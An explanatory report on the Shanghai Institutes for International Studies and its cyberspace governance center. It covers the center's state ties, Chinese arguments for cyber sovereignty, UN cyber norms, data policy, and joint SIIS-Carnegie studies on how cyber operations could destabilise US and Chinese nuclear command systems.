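# The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies on Cyberspace Governance and Norms

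## SIIS, its cyber center and the dispute over who governs cyberspace

The Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) is a Chinese think tank for foreign policy and international affairs. It was founded in 1960 and belongs to the Shanghai municipal government. Since December 2018 it has housed a research center on cyberspace governance, meaning the rules, institutions and practices by which states, companies and technical bodies manage the internet and behavior on it. The center's scholars advise Chinese officials, publish under their own names and meet foreign counterparts. The central, long-running disagreement in their field is whether governments should settle the rules of cyberspace among themselves or share that work with the companies, engineers and civic groups that build and use the network.

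### A think tank on the public payroll

In the *Introduction* on its website, SIIS describes itself as one of China's earliest government-affiliated think tanks for international studies and as a "foreign ministry-accredited policy advisory institution". Its first president, Jin Zhonghua, was then a vice mayor of Shanghai. Today it has six institutes, eight area studies centers and two academic journals, one in Chinese and one in English. In 2019 the foreign ministry named it a key institute for policy research for the fourth time, according to SIIS's annual report for that year.

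Nearly all of SIIS's money is public. It expects an income of 64.46 million yuan in 2026, of which 56.07 million is a state appropriation, according to its departmental budget, *上海市2026年市级部门预算* (2026). Most of the rest, 7 million, is commissioned research, which SIIS's table of performance targets, *2026年度项目绩效目标汇总表*, defines as projects and consultancy assigned by the state and superior departments.

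Much of the work this money pays for is never made public, including internal reports (*neican*) for party and state officials. According to its spending self-assessment, *财政项目支出绩效自评表*, SIIS submitted 463 of these reports in 2025, partly through channels such as the Communist Party's General Office and propaganda department, and the recipients accepted more than half. Leaders wrote comments on 34: six from the most senior central leaders, 13 from other central leaders and 15 from leaders of Shanghai. These comments count toward the institute's score. For 2026, SIIS has promised at least 430 reports, with comments on at least 5 percent.

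In 2018 SIIS wrote 212 internal reports, 35 of which drew comments, according to *2018年度学术交流工作经费绩效评价报告* (2019), an evaluation that SIIS commissioned from a Shanghai appraisal firm. If SIIS counted the same way in 2018 and 2025, its output more than doubled between those years without drawing more comments from its leaders.

### The cyber center and its several descriptions

The fullest account of the cyber center is a short profile in Levite, Lyu and colleagues' *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (2021), a joint study by SIIS and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. SIIS founded the center in December 2018 with the National Defense University of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), Fudan, Nanjing and Xiamen universities, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and other institutions. Its stated purpose is to study cybersecurity and national cyber strategies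 and to promote international mechanisms for governing cyberspace. According to the profile, it "serves the highest levels of Chinese policymaking" in cyberspace administration and foreign relations, among other areas.

The same profile lists three American institutions among the foreign partners: Carnegie itself, MIT, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. Two partners belong to the UN system, its crime prevention commission and the AI and robotics center of UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute. The list also includes Leiden University in the Netherlands and Russia's Academy of Military Sciences.

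Some of these links are publicly documented. SIIS and UNICRI held a two-day symposium in Shanghai with more than 30 scholars in the month the center opened, as SIIS reported in *International Symposium on "Artificial Intelligence--Reshaping National Security" held in Shanghai* (2018). Lu Chuanying, who ran the center in its early years, had been a visiting fellow at CSIS. The list doesn't show how deep each partnership went, and a single conference could be enough for a partner to be included.

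The center opened while the government was supporting research on cyberspace governance. In July 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and the education ministry approved ten university bases for research on the subject, according to Tongji University's *Tongji Base for Research on International Governance of Cyberspace* (2021). Fudan, which co-founded the center, hosts another of the ten, according to FDDI, the Fudan institute that incubated it. The visitor log in the 2019 evaluation of SIIS also lists a consultation with the cyberspace administration on 29 June 2018, attended by 24 people.

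SIIS has given different accounts of who backs the center. The 2021 profile lists the military university and the civilian institutions, but no internet regulator. SIIS's *Introduction* includes the center among its joint ventures with government and academic partners, and names the partner as the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the party's top body for internet policy. According to the 2019 evaluation, the center belongs to the State Informatization Expert Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the government on digital policy, and the Cyberspace Administration placed it at SIIS.

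These accounts can all be true. The Cyberspace Administration doubles as the commission's office, which would explain why one SIIS document names the regulator and another names the commission. Most likely, the regulator's advisory committee lent the center its name and standing, SIIS hosted it, and the universities joined as research partners. A foreign reader who had only the 2021 profile would have learned that the center served policymakers in cyberspace administration, but not that SIIS regarded their commission as its partner.

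Lu's title also varies. He is the center's director in the English edition of the 2021 study and its 秘书长, or secretary-general, in the Chinese edition, *关于中美建立网络-核指挥、控制与通信系统稳定性的报告* (2021). His English profile on the SIIS site, *Lu Chuanying*, also has "Secretary General", so the difference is not simply a matter of language. In Chinese organizations a secretary-general usually runs the daily work, often under a more senior figurehead. Neither edition lists anyone above him, and in practice he was the person foreign partners dealt with.

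The center's English name has also varied. It was the Center for Cyberspace International Governance in the 2019 annual report and the Research Center for Global Cyberspace Governance in the 2021 study. SIIS now calls it the Center for International Cyberspace Governance on its site, and the center's remit has since widened to include artificial intelligence. The Chinese name, 网络空间国际治理研究中心, is the same in the 2019 evaluation and the 2021 study.

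### What the official ties tell a reader

SIIS is badly placed to act as an outside critic of Chinese cyber policy because the state funds its research, commissions part of it and evaluates the results. Lu's profile mentions projects sponsored by the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. SIIS's 2025 self-assessment lists taking part in the formation, publicity and practice of China's diplomatic thought among its goals, so its work includes both studying policy and promoting it. When an SIIS scholar agrees with the Chinese government about who hacked whom, for example, that agreement adds little evidence for the government's claim.

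Government funding identifies the customer but doesn't show that an official dictated or cleared a particular text, so it would be a mistake to treat every SIIS article as a government statement. Ministries also have some reason to pay for new ideas rather than a repetition of the official line. SIIS had foreign clients too. Of the 67 research projects it had under way in 2018, overseas institutions commissioned seven and central ministries commissioned 23. For an outside reader, the most informative passages are probably those in which a scholar concedes a weakness in the Chinese position or proposes something that Beijing has not yet endorsed.

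Having access to policymakers is also different from influencing them. The center serves top policymakers by its own account. A leader's comment on a memorandum shows that someone important read it, and recipients who accept a report may not have acted on it. Outsiders cannot read the memoranda, so they cannot check whether SIIS scholars give officials the same advice they give the public.

### Two models and a claim of sovereignty

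Under the **multistakeholder model**, governments run the internet together with companies, technical bodies and civil society. The standard example is ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates the world's domain names and gives governments an advisory role. Under the **multilateral model**, governments negotiate the rules among themselves, mainly in the United Nations, and consult others as they see fit. Most liberal democracies favor the first model, and China and Russia are the main advocates of the second. The two camps do talk to each other. For example, Sally Costerton, an ICANN senior vice president, visited SIIS in November 2018, a month before the cyber center opened.

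China's preference rests on **cyber sovereignty**, the claim that a state has supreme authority over networks, data and online activity on its territory, free from outside interference. Hao Yeli, a retired PLA major general from outside SIIS, wrote one of the more careful defenses of the idea. *A Three-Perspective Theory of Cyber Sovereignty* (2017) responds to three standard criticisms: that cyber sovereignty would break the internet into national pieces, license censorship, and exclude everyone except governments.

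Hao answers by dividing cyberspace into three layers and claiming a different degree of sovereignty in each. She argues that states should jointly give up some authority over the bottom layer, the physical and technical infrastructure, to the international community, because common standards keep the network connected. In the middle layer, which holds the applications and platforms of daily life, governments and other parties should share control in proportions that suit local conditions. The top layer covers the political regime, law, political security and ideology, and here the state should give up no authority. Under this scheme the two models are compatible, since the multistakeholder model fits the lower layers and the multilateral model fits the top. Hao also expects China to scale down its firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, as security and mutual trust improve.

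Eric Rosenbach and Shu Min Chong of Harvard's Belfer Center replied in 2019. They granted that the theory was more nuanced than China's official cyber strategy of 2017, because it gave citizens and the international community a place in governance. But they doubted that relying on states to restrain themselves would prevent excessive interference, and they found the theory's definitions abstract and short of examples. They also thought state-centered governance impractical, because private companies and engineers have so much of the expertise. They added that no model of governance can excuse a government for denying people privacy and human rights.

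Their first objection is the hardest to answer. Hao's layers limit state power only if someone other than the state decides what belongs in the top layer, the core, and she leaves that decision to the government. A social media platform counts as an application in her scheme, but a government that sees online opinion as a threat to its rule can move the platform into the core whenever it likes. The objection about expertise is weaker against her than against cruder versions of cyber sovereignty, because she leaves room for companies and experts in the lower layers.

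The exchange grew out of a **track-two dialogue**, a series of unofficial talks between scholars and former officials of different countries. SIIS's cyber scholars have done much of their foreign work through such talks.

### From expert groups to a permanent UN body

The dispute is about what the rules should be as well as who makes them. **Cyber norms** are shared expectations, mostly not legally binding, about how states should behave in cyberspace. One such norm is that a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. States have negotiated these norms mostly at the UN, where six Groups of Governmental Experts met between 2004 and 2021, each with 15 to 25 members chosen by governments. The 2013 group agreed that international law and state sovereignty apply to cyberspace, and the 2015 group produced eleven voluntary norms. The next group ended in 2017 without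 a report.

In December 2018, the month SIIS opened its center, the General Assembly then split the work between two groups. It approved a Russian proposal for an Open-Ended Working Group, which any member state could join, and an American proposal for another expert group. A second and final working group finished in July 2025 with a consensus to set up a permanent body, usually called the Global Mechanism. The General Assembly established it that December, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

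As of early December 2026, the UN's new Global Mechanism on ICT security has settled little of substance. Its members elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair at an organizational session in March, where Russia disputed how she was nominated and insisted on consensus for every decision, as Digital Watch reported in *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. The Mechanism held its first full session on 20–24 July. Two thematic groups, one on specific security challenges and one on helping countries build cyber capacity, are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December, according to the calendar of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The Mechanism works in five-year cycles, each ending in a review conference.

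The formal rules of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security favor the multilateral model. Under the rules published by UNODA, only member states can negotiate and make decisions, while companies, academics and civic groups have a "strictly consultative" role. Any state can keep such a group out by objecting, without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, found in *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* that governments blocked 50 of the 92 applications in the first round.

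States have not settled what the rules should contain. Some consider the existing norms sufficient and want them implemented, while others want new binding law. At the July session the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association for information security. Since the Mechanism decides by consensus, either camp can block the other. Near-term prospects are modest, and EU Cyber Direct includes a working directory of national contact points among them. Such a directory is a **confidence-building measure**, a step that lowers the risk of one state misreading another's actions. Hotlines and advance notice of exercises serve the same purpose.

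The Chinese government presents itself as a defender of what the UN has already agreed. Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, told a conference in Singapore in 2024 that the UN framework of responsible state behavior was "the only universally accepted international rule for cyberspace" (translation by the newsletter Geopolitechs). He also accused an unnamed country, recognizably the United States, of breaking the framework by treating other states' critical infrastructure as a legitimate target. American officials accuse China of much the same thing.

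The dispute between the United States and China also involves nuclear weapons. The two governments have different understandings of **strategic stability**, a condition in which nuclear-armed rivals have no incentive to strike first or to escalate a crisis. Levite and colleagues explain that Washington has based its policy toward Russia on mutual vulnerability but has never done so with China, so Chinese strategists worry about an American first strike that would cripple their smaller arsenal. American strategists worry more that China will use force against its neighbors and keep the United States from defending its allies. A cyber intrusion into a nuclear command system could increase both fears, and SIIS and Carnegie began a joint project on that danger in 2017, before the cyber center existed.

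## What SIIS scholars argued about sovereignty, norms and data, 2016 to 2022

Lu Chuanying produced much of SIIS's public commentary on cyberspace in these years. He defended cyber sovereignty, as the government did, but in a more limited form than the fullest Chinese statements of the doctrine, and he sometimes admitted faults on the Chinese side. From 2020 he also wrote about data, while Beijing was making new data laws at home and proposing new rules abroad.

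### Lu's argument in 2016

In 2016 Lu considered the rivalry between the United States and China the most important in cyberspace, and he thought the two governments could manage it. Xi Jinping and Barack Obama had agreed in September 2015 to share information, fight cybercrime and work on basic norms of state behavior. They also set up a high-level dialogue and a hotline. In *Cyber strategies of great powers* (2016), Lu took these steps as a sign that both sides wanted to ease tensions. In the text published by China-US Focus, he added that the agreement had become a prototype, because the United States and South Korea, and China and Britain, soon signed similar ones.

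Edward Snowden's disclosure in 2013 of mass surveillance by American intelligence was the background to these arguments. Lu thought it had made cooperation between the major powers harder, and the United States and Russia soon called theirs off. In *China's Emerging Cyberspace Strategy* (2016), he wrote that the disclosures had added to distrust of American internet companies within China, where calls for home-grown technology were growing. He also thought that other governments, which had been targets too, had become more willing to accept cyber sovereignty as legitimate.

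Lu presented sovereignty as a defensive idea. In *Groundless to Blame China for Cyberspace Woes* (2016), he described it as an extension of the principle of non-interference and "a kind of passive response" to Western criticism and American spying. He argued that China was not a leader in cyberspace and wanted to take part in internet governance on an equal footing, not replace its existing architecture. This was milder than much of what other Chinese scholars were writing. In *Global Internet Governance in Chinese Academic Literature* (2016), Arsène found that the scholars she sampled saw the internet as a disorderly space in which hegemons reproduce their domination of the world.

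Lu could leave the technical architecture alone because he thought governance now covered much more than that. In a 2025 article, *Security Dilemmas, Evolutionary Order of Cyberspace, and the Chinese Solution*, he described a shift from simple "internet governance" to a wider governance of politics, security and the economy. This distinction helps the Chinese case because engineers and companies have a strong claim to decide how domain names work, but a much weaker one to decide what counts as an act of aggression. His 2016 essays present companies mainly as parties with an interest in calm relations between the two governments, and hardly at all as makers of rules.

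In his advice to Beijing, he wrote that China had historically based its policies on domestic conditions and had failed to foresee their effects abroad. It had also published so little about its cyber strategy that foreigners misread it. He wanted the two countries to go beyond their working group on cybercrime and build a broader mechanism for regulating behavior and sharing information about malicious activity.

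### The doctrine in four versions

The fullest source for the doctrine itself is *Sovereignty in Cyberspace: Theory and Practice*, which a group of Chinese universities and research institutes published in four versions between 2019 and 2023. These are not government statements, but they are all based on Xi's 2015 speech to the World Internet Conference. From the second version on, they are also based on China's 2016 cybersecurity law and its 2017 international cyber strategy.

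The first version of *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2019), by the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations and others, lists the rights of a state. A state may choose its own path of development, take part in global governance as an equal, legislate, administer, judge, and defend itself. If someone abroad harms its interests online, it may ask the country concerned for judicial assistance.

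*Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), by Wuhan University and others, explicitly included data in the definition of sovereignty and added duties to the rights. Under these duties, states must not intrude on one another's important systems, interfere in one another's affairs or knowingly let others use their territory for harmful operations, and they must protect the lawful interests of people and organizations online. The paper also widened one of the rights, allowing a state to claim jurisdiction over online activity outside its territory if the activity had a "genuine and substantial connection" to that state.

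Version 3.0 (2021) took the largest legal step by declaring sovereignty in cyberspace a binding rule of international law. Under this rule, a state that enters another's network systems without permission commits an internationally wrongful act, even if it causes no damage. The 2020 version had banned such entry only for critical infrastructure and systems closely tied to a country's sovereignty, security and development. According to version 4.0 (2023), the Chinese government took the same view of sovereignty's legal status in a paper it submitted to the UN in 2021. Version 4.0 also adds sections on AI, data governance, satellite internet, economic decoupling and "long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese term for one country applying its laws to people and companies in another.

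SIIS did not sign any of the four documents. The number of signatory institutions grew from three in 2019 to eleven in 2023. The Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a co-founder of SIIS's cyber center, signed all four, and Fudan, another co-founder of the center, joined in 2020. The ten-member expert group behind version 3.0 included a British law professor but nobody from SIIS. The documents do not explain why some institutions joined and others did not.

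The doctrine is more demanding than the versions that individual scholars have defended. Hao Yeli had proposed that states jointly give up some authority over the technical base of the internet. Version 3.0 also divides cyberspace into layers, but it applies state sovereignty to all four, including physical infrastructure and technical standards. At the technical level, it calls only for states to keep their standards compatible with the rest of the internet and respect their international obligations.

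Taken literally, the rule against unauthorized entry outlaws ordinary espionage through computer networks, which states practice widely. But in June 2021, according to the summary on his author page at China-US Focus, Lu asked for serious international discussion of whether cyber intelligence collection is necessary and, if it is, where its boundaries should lie. In *Rules of virtual engagement* (2022), he explained that China considers every form of cyberattack unacceptable, while the United States considers online spying inevitable and wants to regulate it. He also conceded that governments interpret even the few norms the UN's expert groups have endorsed differently, and that they would struggle to monitor or enforce any standard they agreed on. His question about boundaries is more useful to negotiators than a ban that few intelligence services would obey.

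Version 4.0 condemns long-arm jurisdiction as a form of cyber hegemony, yet it keeps the claim to jurisdiction over foreign activity with a real connection to the state. It reconciles the two by requiring that such jurisdiction be necessary, reasonable and exercised with restraint. But there is no agreed judge of what is reasonable, so a government can defend its own use of this jurisdiction as lawful while calling a rival's abusive.

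### Repression, fragmentation and the Chinese replies

In July 2016, Lu named the two main foreign objections: that Chinese control of the internet violates human rights, and that cyber sovereignty, if China exports it, will fragment the internet.

He answered the first by arguing that Western countries lean toward freedom and Chinese society toward order. Chinese readers, he said, tend to believe a rumor that the authorities leave online, because they assume the government has tacitly accepted it. He concluded that most of the public does not object when regulators delete harmful material. He thought the real problem was competence, because officials with uneven skills and backward technology often managed content excessively or ineffectively.

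The admission that control can be excessive matters because it comes from a scholar who advises the regulator, but the rest of the reply is weak. Lu cited no survey for his claim about public opinion, and it is hard to know how many people object when the government deletes their objections. Rumor control had also served as a political tool. China Media Project's *Two share a boat* (2015) recalled that Lu Wei, the head of the country's internet regulator, had led a campaign in 2013 against influential Weibo users, followed by threats of harsh penalties for spreading "irresponsible rumours". The article concluded that inside China sovereignty had meant repression. Training censors better would not answer that objection, which is about the purpose of censorship.

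The Chinese side has a better answer on fragmentation. Lu wrote that a divided internet would not serve China's interests, which is plausible, since Xi was encouraging Chinese internet companies to expand abroad. Every version of *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* denies that sovereignty means isolation, and the versions from 2021 on tell states to avoid fragmenting the internet. But this assurance mostly concerns the connections between networks. A government can keep its network connected and still divide the internet by restricting which foreign sites and services people can reach, as China's does.

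### A forecast of Biden's cyber policy

SIIS applied its views to the new American administration in *Competition without Catastrophe*, published in early February 2021, about two weeks after Joe Biden took office. The cyber center led the task force that wrote it, and senior scholars at other Chinese think tanks contributed. Chen Dongxiao, SIIS's president, summarized the result in *Safeguarding Strategic Stability to Promote Common Well-being* (2021).

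The task force expected a partial return to Obama's approach. It expected Biden to restore White House leadership on cyber policy, improve coordination between departments, and work more closely with companies, allies and international bodies. It thought he would keep most of Donald Trump's China policy, including what it called "containment and suppression". It also expected fierce competition in digital technology and a sharper contest over the rules of cyberspace, and thought American talk of an ideological conflict would hinder stable relations. It still saw room for cooperation. Sarah Zheng wrote in *Cybersecurity*, a news report for the *South China Morning Post*, that the task force expected Biden to resume cyber talks gradually.

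Five recommendations followed:

- The two governments should resume cyber talks, especially on digital trade, cross-border data flows, cybercrime and state behavior.
- Their militaries should restore the mechanisms they had for preventing and controlling crises.
- Both countries should reaffirm international law as the guide for cyberspace and work out which legal norms apply in a crisis.
- They should cooperate on digital trade, starting with a "Digital Trade and Public Health Alliance" against the pandemic.
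- They should revive high-level talks on science and technology, and agree on where cooperation ends and national security begins.

The task force's forecast of competition proved correct, though this was the easiest part to get right because the new administration had already signaled a hard line. Looking back on Biden's China policy, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described vigorous competition in technology, military posture and economic resilience, paired with restraint, under the motto "Competition, not conflict". Washington also worked through coalitions, as the task force predicted, and in October 2021 it gathered some 30 governments, without China, for a summit on ransomware. The task force's picture of a revived partnership with business was incomplete, because Biden's national cybersecurity strategy also called for new regulation and for shifting liability for vulnerable software,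 as the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, noted.

Six months into Biden's term, Lu wrote in *How to Rebuild Cybertrust* (2021) that the 2015 agreement still mattered, but that without follow-up, cooperation had made little progress and confrontation had intensified. Part of the problem, he argued, was that arms controllers can count nuclear weapons but nobody can measure cyber capabilities accurately, so neither side can verify the other's promises. He concluded that governments would have to rebuild trust by changing their policies, but he asked for changes only from the United States. He wanted it to make fewer public accusations of hacking, end Trump's Clean Network program, which aimed to keep Chinese firms out of other countries' networks, and stop suppressing Huawei and other companies.

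American experts gave a different account. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations told a congressional commission in February 2022, in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, that the United States had tried for almost a decade to shape Chinese behavior through dialogue and pressure, without success. He attributed this to a real disagreement about industrial espionage and how international law applies, which more talks would not resolve. In September 2022 Lu was still calling for sustained dialogue and confidence-building measures, the first two items on the task force's list. Some exchanges had taken place by the end of Biden's term, but the Global Times article *US urged to explore pathways for coexistence in cyberspace with China* describes them alongside new accusations from both sides.

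### Data borders and a global initiative

Lu's most independent writing on data concerns Chinese law. In May 2020 legislators were drafting one law on personal information and another on data security. In *Data Security Legislation Must Balance the Needs of All Sides* (2020), Lu pointed out that the same data is private information to an individual, a commercial resource to a company and a tool of public security to the government. The first law started from citizens' privacy and the second from state security, so the two could conflict. He urged the legislature to let the public take part as far as possible, make the two laws compatible and admit that it would have to choose between interests. He did not say whether privacy or security should take priority when they conflict.

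That September the foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced the Global Data Security Initiative, a set of eight commitments translated in DigiChina's *Translation* (2020). Six apply to states:

- keep supply chains open and judge data security on the facts;
- do not damage other countries' critical infrastructure or steal important data;
- do not conduct mass surveillance of other countries;
- do not force domestic companies to bring home data they collect abroad;
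- do not take data located in another country directly from companies or individuals;
- go through judicial assistance when police need data from abroad.

The other two tell technology companies not to build backdoors into their products and not to exploit users' dependence on them.

Several of these were aimed at the United States, and many observers saw the whole initiative as a reply to the Clean Network program, according to DigiChina's *China's 'Global Data Security Initiative'* (2022). Lu welcomed the initiative within days in the Chinese edition of the *Global Times*. In *全球数据安全,美国也该担起责任* ("The United States Should Also Take Responsibility for Global Data Security", 2020), he accused Washington of blocking UN rules, suppressing foreign companies and obtaining other countries' data improperly. He said the initiative firmly defended China's cyber sovereignty. He also warned that it would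 need heavy promotion to gain influence, and advised Beijing to take it to the UN, the G20, BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and to cite it in bilateral cyber talks.

Chinese diplomats did seek partners, but his article doesn't show that he prompted them to. Li (2022) reported in *China's Data Security Cooperation Initiatives and Their Implications* that by mid-2022 China had negotiated data security frameworks with Arab states and with Central Asian countries. She expected these frameworks to intensify China's rivalry with the United States.

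The initiative leaves China's own restrictions almost untouched. Its fourth commitment concerns data that companies gather abroad, so a government may still order them to keep domestic data at home. *China's Global Initiative on Data Security has a message for Europe*, published by MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, described strong localization requirements as a familiar part of Beijing's vision. For 2021, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, counted 144 such measures in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier. China had the most, with 29, compared with 12 in India and nine in Russia.

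When asked about those figures in July 2021, Lu told the *South China Morning Post* that countries were imposing "data borders" in the name of national security because they saw data as a strategic resource. Many wanted to store it locally so that it would not become "other countries' production factor for free". SIIS reposted the article as *Prof. Lu Chuanying interviewed by SCMP on cross-border data flow* (2021). His explanation is frank because it gives an economic motive for rules that governments usually justify by security. It is also hard to reconcile with Wang Yi's speech, which condemned digital protectionism. The Washington think tank considered localization economically self-defeating because it reduces trade, lowers productivity and raises prices for industries that depend on data. Lu's remark does not rebut that argument, since a country can keep others from using its data for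 free and still lose more than it gains.

In 2016 he had reported a widespread belief in China that there would be no harsh rules against foreign companies. By 2021, however, American firms such as Apple and Tesla had to store their Chinese customers' data in China. A new law also restricted the export of the state's "core data", a term the government had not yet defined. A company that sent such data abroad without approval could be fined up to 10 million yuan and shut down.

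SIIS scholars seem to have published little on data governance after 2022. Work on the subject continued elsewhere in China, and in 2023 *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* included a separate section on it, which repeated the initiative's rule against taking data directly from companies in another country.

### Ransomware as common ground

Lu made his most concrete proposal for cooperation in September 2022, after Chinese agencies and companies had begun publicly accusing the United States of cyberattacks. In *Rules of virtual engagement*, he suggested that the two countries set up an international mechanism against ransomware, malicious software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. He argued that both countries suffered from it, so cooperation would bring practical benefits at low cost, build some confidence and encourage other governments to act.

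Ransomware was a sensible choice of subject because the gangs mostly want money, so two governments can oppose them without first settling their dispute over espionage. Participants in the 2021 summit had likewise called for nations to share information better, according to HSToday, a news site on homeland security. But Lu gave the idea a single paragraph and did not say who would run the mechanism, what its members would share or how they would treat a country that sheltered criminals.

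He also assumed that the two governments could agree on which attacks were criminal. In 2024 Washington attributed the Volt Typhoon hacking campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, and Chinese cybersecurity agencies replied that an international ransomware organization was responsible. A joint body would have had to decide whether that case was crime or state action before acting on it.

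## Two joint studies with the Carnegie Endowment, 2017 to 2022

SIIS's cyber scholars put many of these arguments to American specialists in two joint studies with the Carnegie Endowment. The first, by Levite and colleagues (2021), covers cyber operations against nuclear command systems. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (2022), edited by Levite, Lu and colleagues, is a collection of essays about governments that openly accuse one another of hacking. Both studies record where the Chinese and American participants disagreed, which shows which of SIIS's ideas the Americans were willing to accept.

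### How the teams wrote the nuclear study

The work took about four years. The teams held working-group meetings in Washington in March 2017 and in Beijing in June 2017, October 2018 and November 2019. They also held seminars in Shanghai in January 2018 and Beijing in March 2019, and more than ten sessions online. At first the participants weren't sure they could discuss such a sensitive subject outside government. They went ahead after learning that both governments would welcome the research, though neither promised to endorse the results.

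The Chinese team consisted of Lu Chuanying and Xu Manshu from the cyber center, the arms control scholar Li Bin of Tsinghua University, and Fan Yang, a lawyer at Xiamen University. George Perkovich and Ariel Levite led the work at Carnegie. The teams consulted a retired deputy commander of US Cyber Command, two professors at the PLA's National Defense University and two researchers at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

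The two teams used only public sources, so they could not judge how vulnerable either country's systems are, but officials could discuss the text without revealing secrets. Both teams then went through the translation word by word to produce matching English and Chinese editions.

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American philanthropy, paid for Carnegie's part. The China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong nonprofit, supported SIIS. Tung Chee-hwa, Hong Kong's first chief executive after the 1997 handover, set up the foundation in 2008. He was also a vice chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a body through which the Communist Party cultivates allies outside its ranks. Some American politicians see the foundation as a vehicle for Chinese influence, and in 2018 the University of Texas at Austin declined its money after Senator Ted Cruz objected.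 There is little sign that the foundation's money influenced the American side of the study, since most of the US experts rejected the pledge the Chinese participants favored.

### Why a defender assumes the worst

**NC3** is short for nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Levite and colleagues also include the power supplies and other equipment these systems need.

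Spying on a rival's NC3 can show a government that the rival is preparing to strike or, just as usefully, that it isn't. But spies and saboteurs both start by getting inside the network and mapping it, using largely interchangeable tools. As one veteran operator put it, "when you are in, you are in". A defender who finds an intruder therefore can't tell whether the aim is spying or sabotage.

The defender may not know whether there is an intruder, because the trouble could be a malfunction or a human error. A third party could also be posing as the main rival. In an attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, for example, hackers planted false evidence pointing to North Korea, but investigators eventually traced the attack to Russia.

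Nuclear systems are so secret that intruding cyber operators may not realize they have entered one either, especially when the same network serves conventional forces. China may already use one command system for its conventional and nuclear missiles, and American defense officials expected their planned network linking all the armed services to be intertwined with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

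The imbalance between the arsenals makes misreading more likely. When the study came out, the United States had about 5,800 warheads and China about 200, according to Pentagon figures quoted by the South China Morning Post. Chinese planners already fear a first strike and could easily mistake an intrusion for the start of one. Chinese experts may also underestimate how threatening Chinese spying in American nuclear systems would look, because they assume Washington knows China could never disarm the United States.

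Levite and colleagues single out four types of scenario:

- spying inside the core of a rival's NC3;
- spying in dual-use systems, which serve both conventional and nuclear forces, or in supporting systems such as the electricity supply;
- a cyberattack on those dual-use or supporting systems that is not meant to affect nuclear forces;
- overreaction, when a government that distrusts its rival and fears for its own systems mistakes an accident for an attack.

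An attack on a dual-use system could escalate a crisis toward nuclear war even if neither government wants one and each thinks it is defending itself. Suppose Chinese and American forces are already fighting near Taiwan. American operators disable a communications network to stop China from firing conventional missiles at US ships, without knowing that the network also carries orders to nuclear units. Commanders in Beijing lose contact with some of those units and find foreign code in the network. They recall that the United States has used cyber operations against North Korean missiles before launch, and they cannot rule out a coming strike on their own deterrent. They put warheads on missiles and authorize local commanders to fire if they lose contact with Beijing. American satellites detect the activity, and officials in Washington who had only wanted to protect their ships come under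 pressure to destroy the missiles first.

That sequence is invented, but Levite and colleagues discuss most of its steps. They cannot show how likely it is, because they argue from how the systems and organizations work, not from a record of nuclear alerts set off by hackers. They concede that an intrusion might frighten an adversary into caution, which is one reason governments are reluctant to rule such operations out, but conclude that the possible harm could far outweigh that benefit.

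### What each government could do

Some of the remedies need no agreement between the two countries. The study recommends that each government review its own cyber operations at five levels:

- policy officials consider how other governments and the public would react if they discovered the operation;
- technical experts check whether the code will work as intended, spread too far or end up in use against its makers;
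- commanders confirm that operators act within an authorized chain of command;
- intelligence officials weigh what sources and methods the country would lose through exposure;
- lawyers examine both the tool and the planned operation.

Perkovich and Levite also proposed in Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* that independent "red teams" assess sensitive operations, because the people who propose an operation should not be the only ones to review it. They advised leaders to assume that the other side will eventually discover the operation.

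These reviews are the most practical proposal in the study, since either government can start them immediately and in secret. But secret reviews don't reassure the other side. American experts feared that China's military and intelligence agencies were so compartmentalized that political leaders could not supervise cyber operations properly. The teams therefore wanted each government to assure the other that any operation that might affect NC3 would need very senior approval.

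They also examined four mutual restraints. The governments could promise to stay out of the core of each other's NC3. They could let only the leaders who would authorize the use of nuclear weapons decide to attack it. They could agree not to target satellites important for nuclear warning and communications. Each could also promise to control third parties, including its proxies, hackers on its territory, users of cyber tools it had developed, and allies under its influence.

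A promise to stay out of core NC3 is hard to write because neither government wants to describe its nuclear network. The teams suggested that the two governments could agree on a general description, or that each could give the other a list of its own choosing. The governments could also skip the list, and one that found an intruder in a core system would notify the other, which would then be expected to withdraw. This would reveal less than a list, because the defender would identify a system as sensitive only after someone had broken into it.

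### Where the teams split

Chinese participants generally welcomed a pledge to stay out of core NC3. They thought it would reduce the pressure on China to build more nuclear weapons and raise their alert level. Most of the American experts considered the pledge undesirable or impractical. They assumed that China would start any conflict, and they did not want to give up a means of limiting what it could do next. They also doubted that China would keep the pledge.

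The Americans stressed the shared interest in controlling third parties and said that Chinese steps would help build trust. This time it was the Chinese experts who doubted that such commitments were feasible in the political climate of the time.

Each side was more willing to endorse a promise that seemed to require more of the other. The Chinese participants said that China was not inclined to attack American NC3 because it probably could not do so effectively, so the pledge would have required little of Beijing. Controlling third parties would also have burdened Washington, however, because the proposal covered allies and stolen or leaked American hacking tools.

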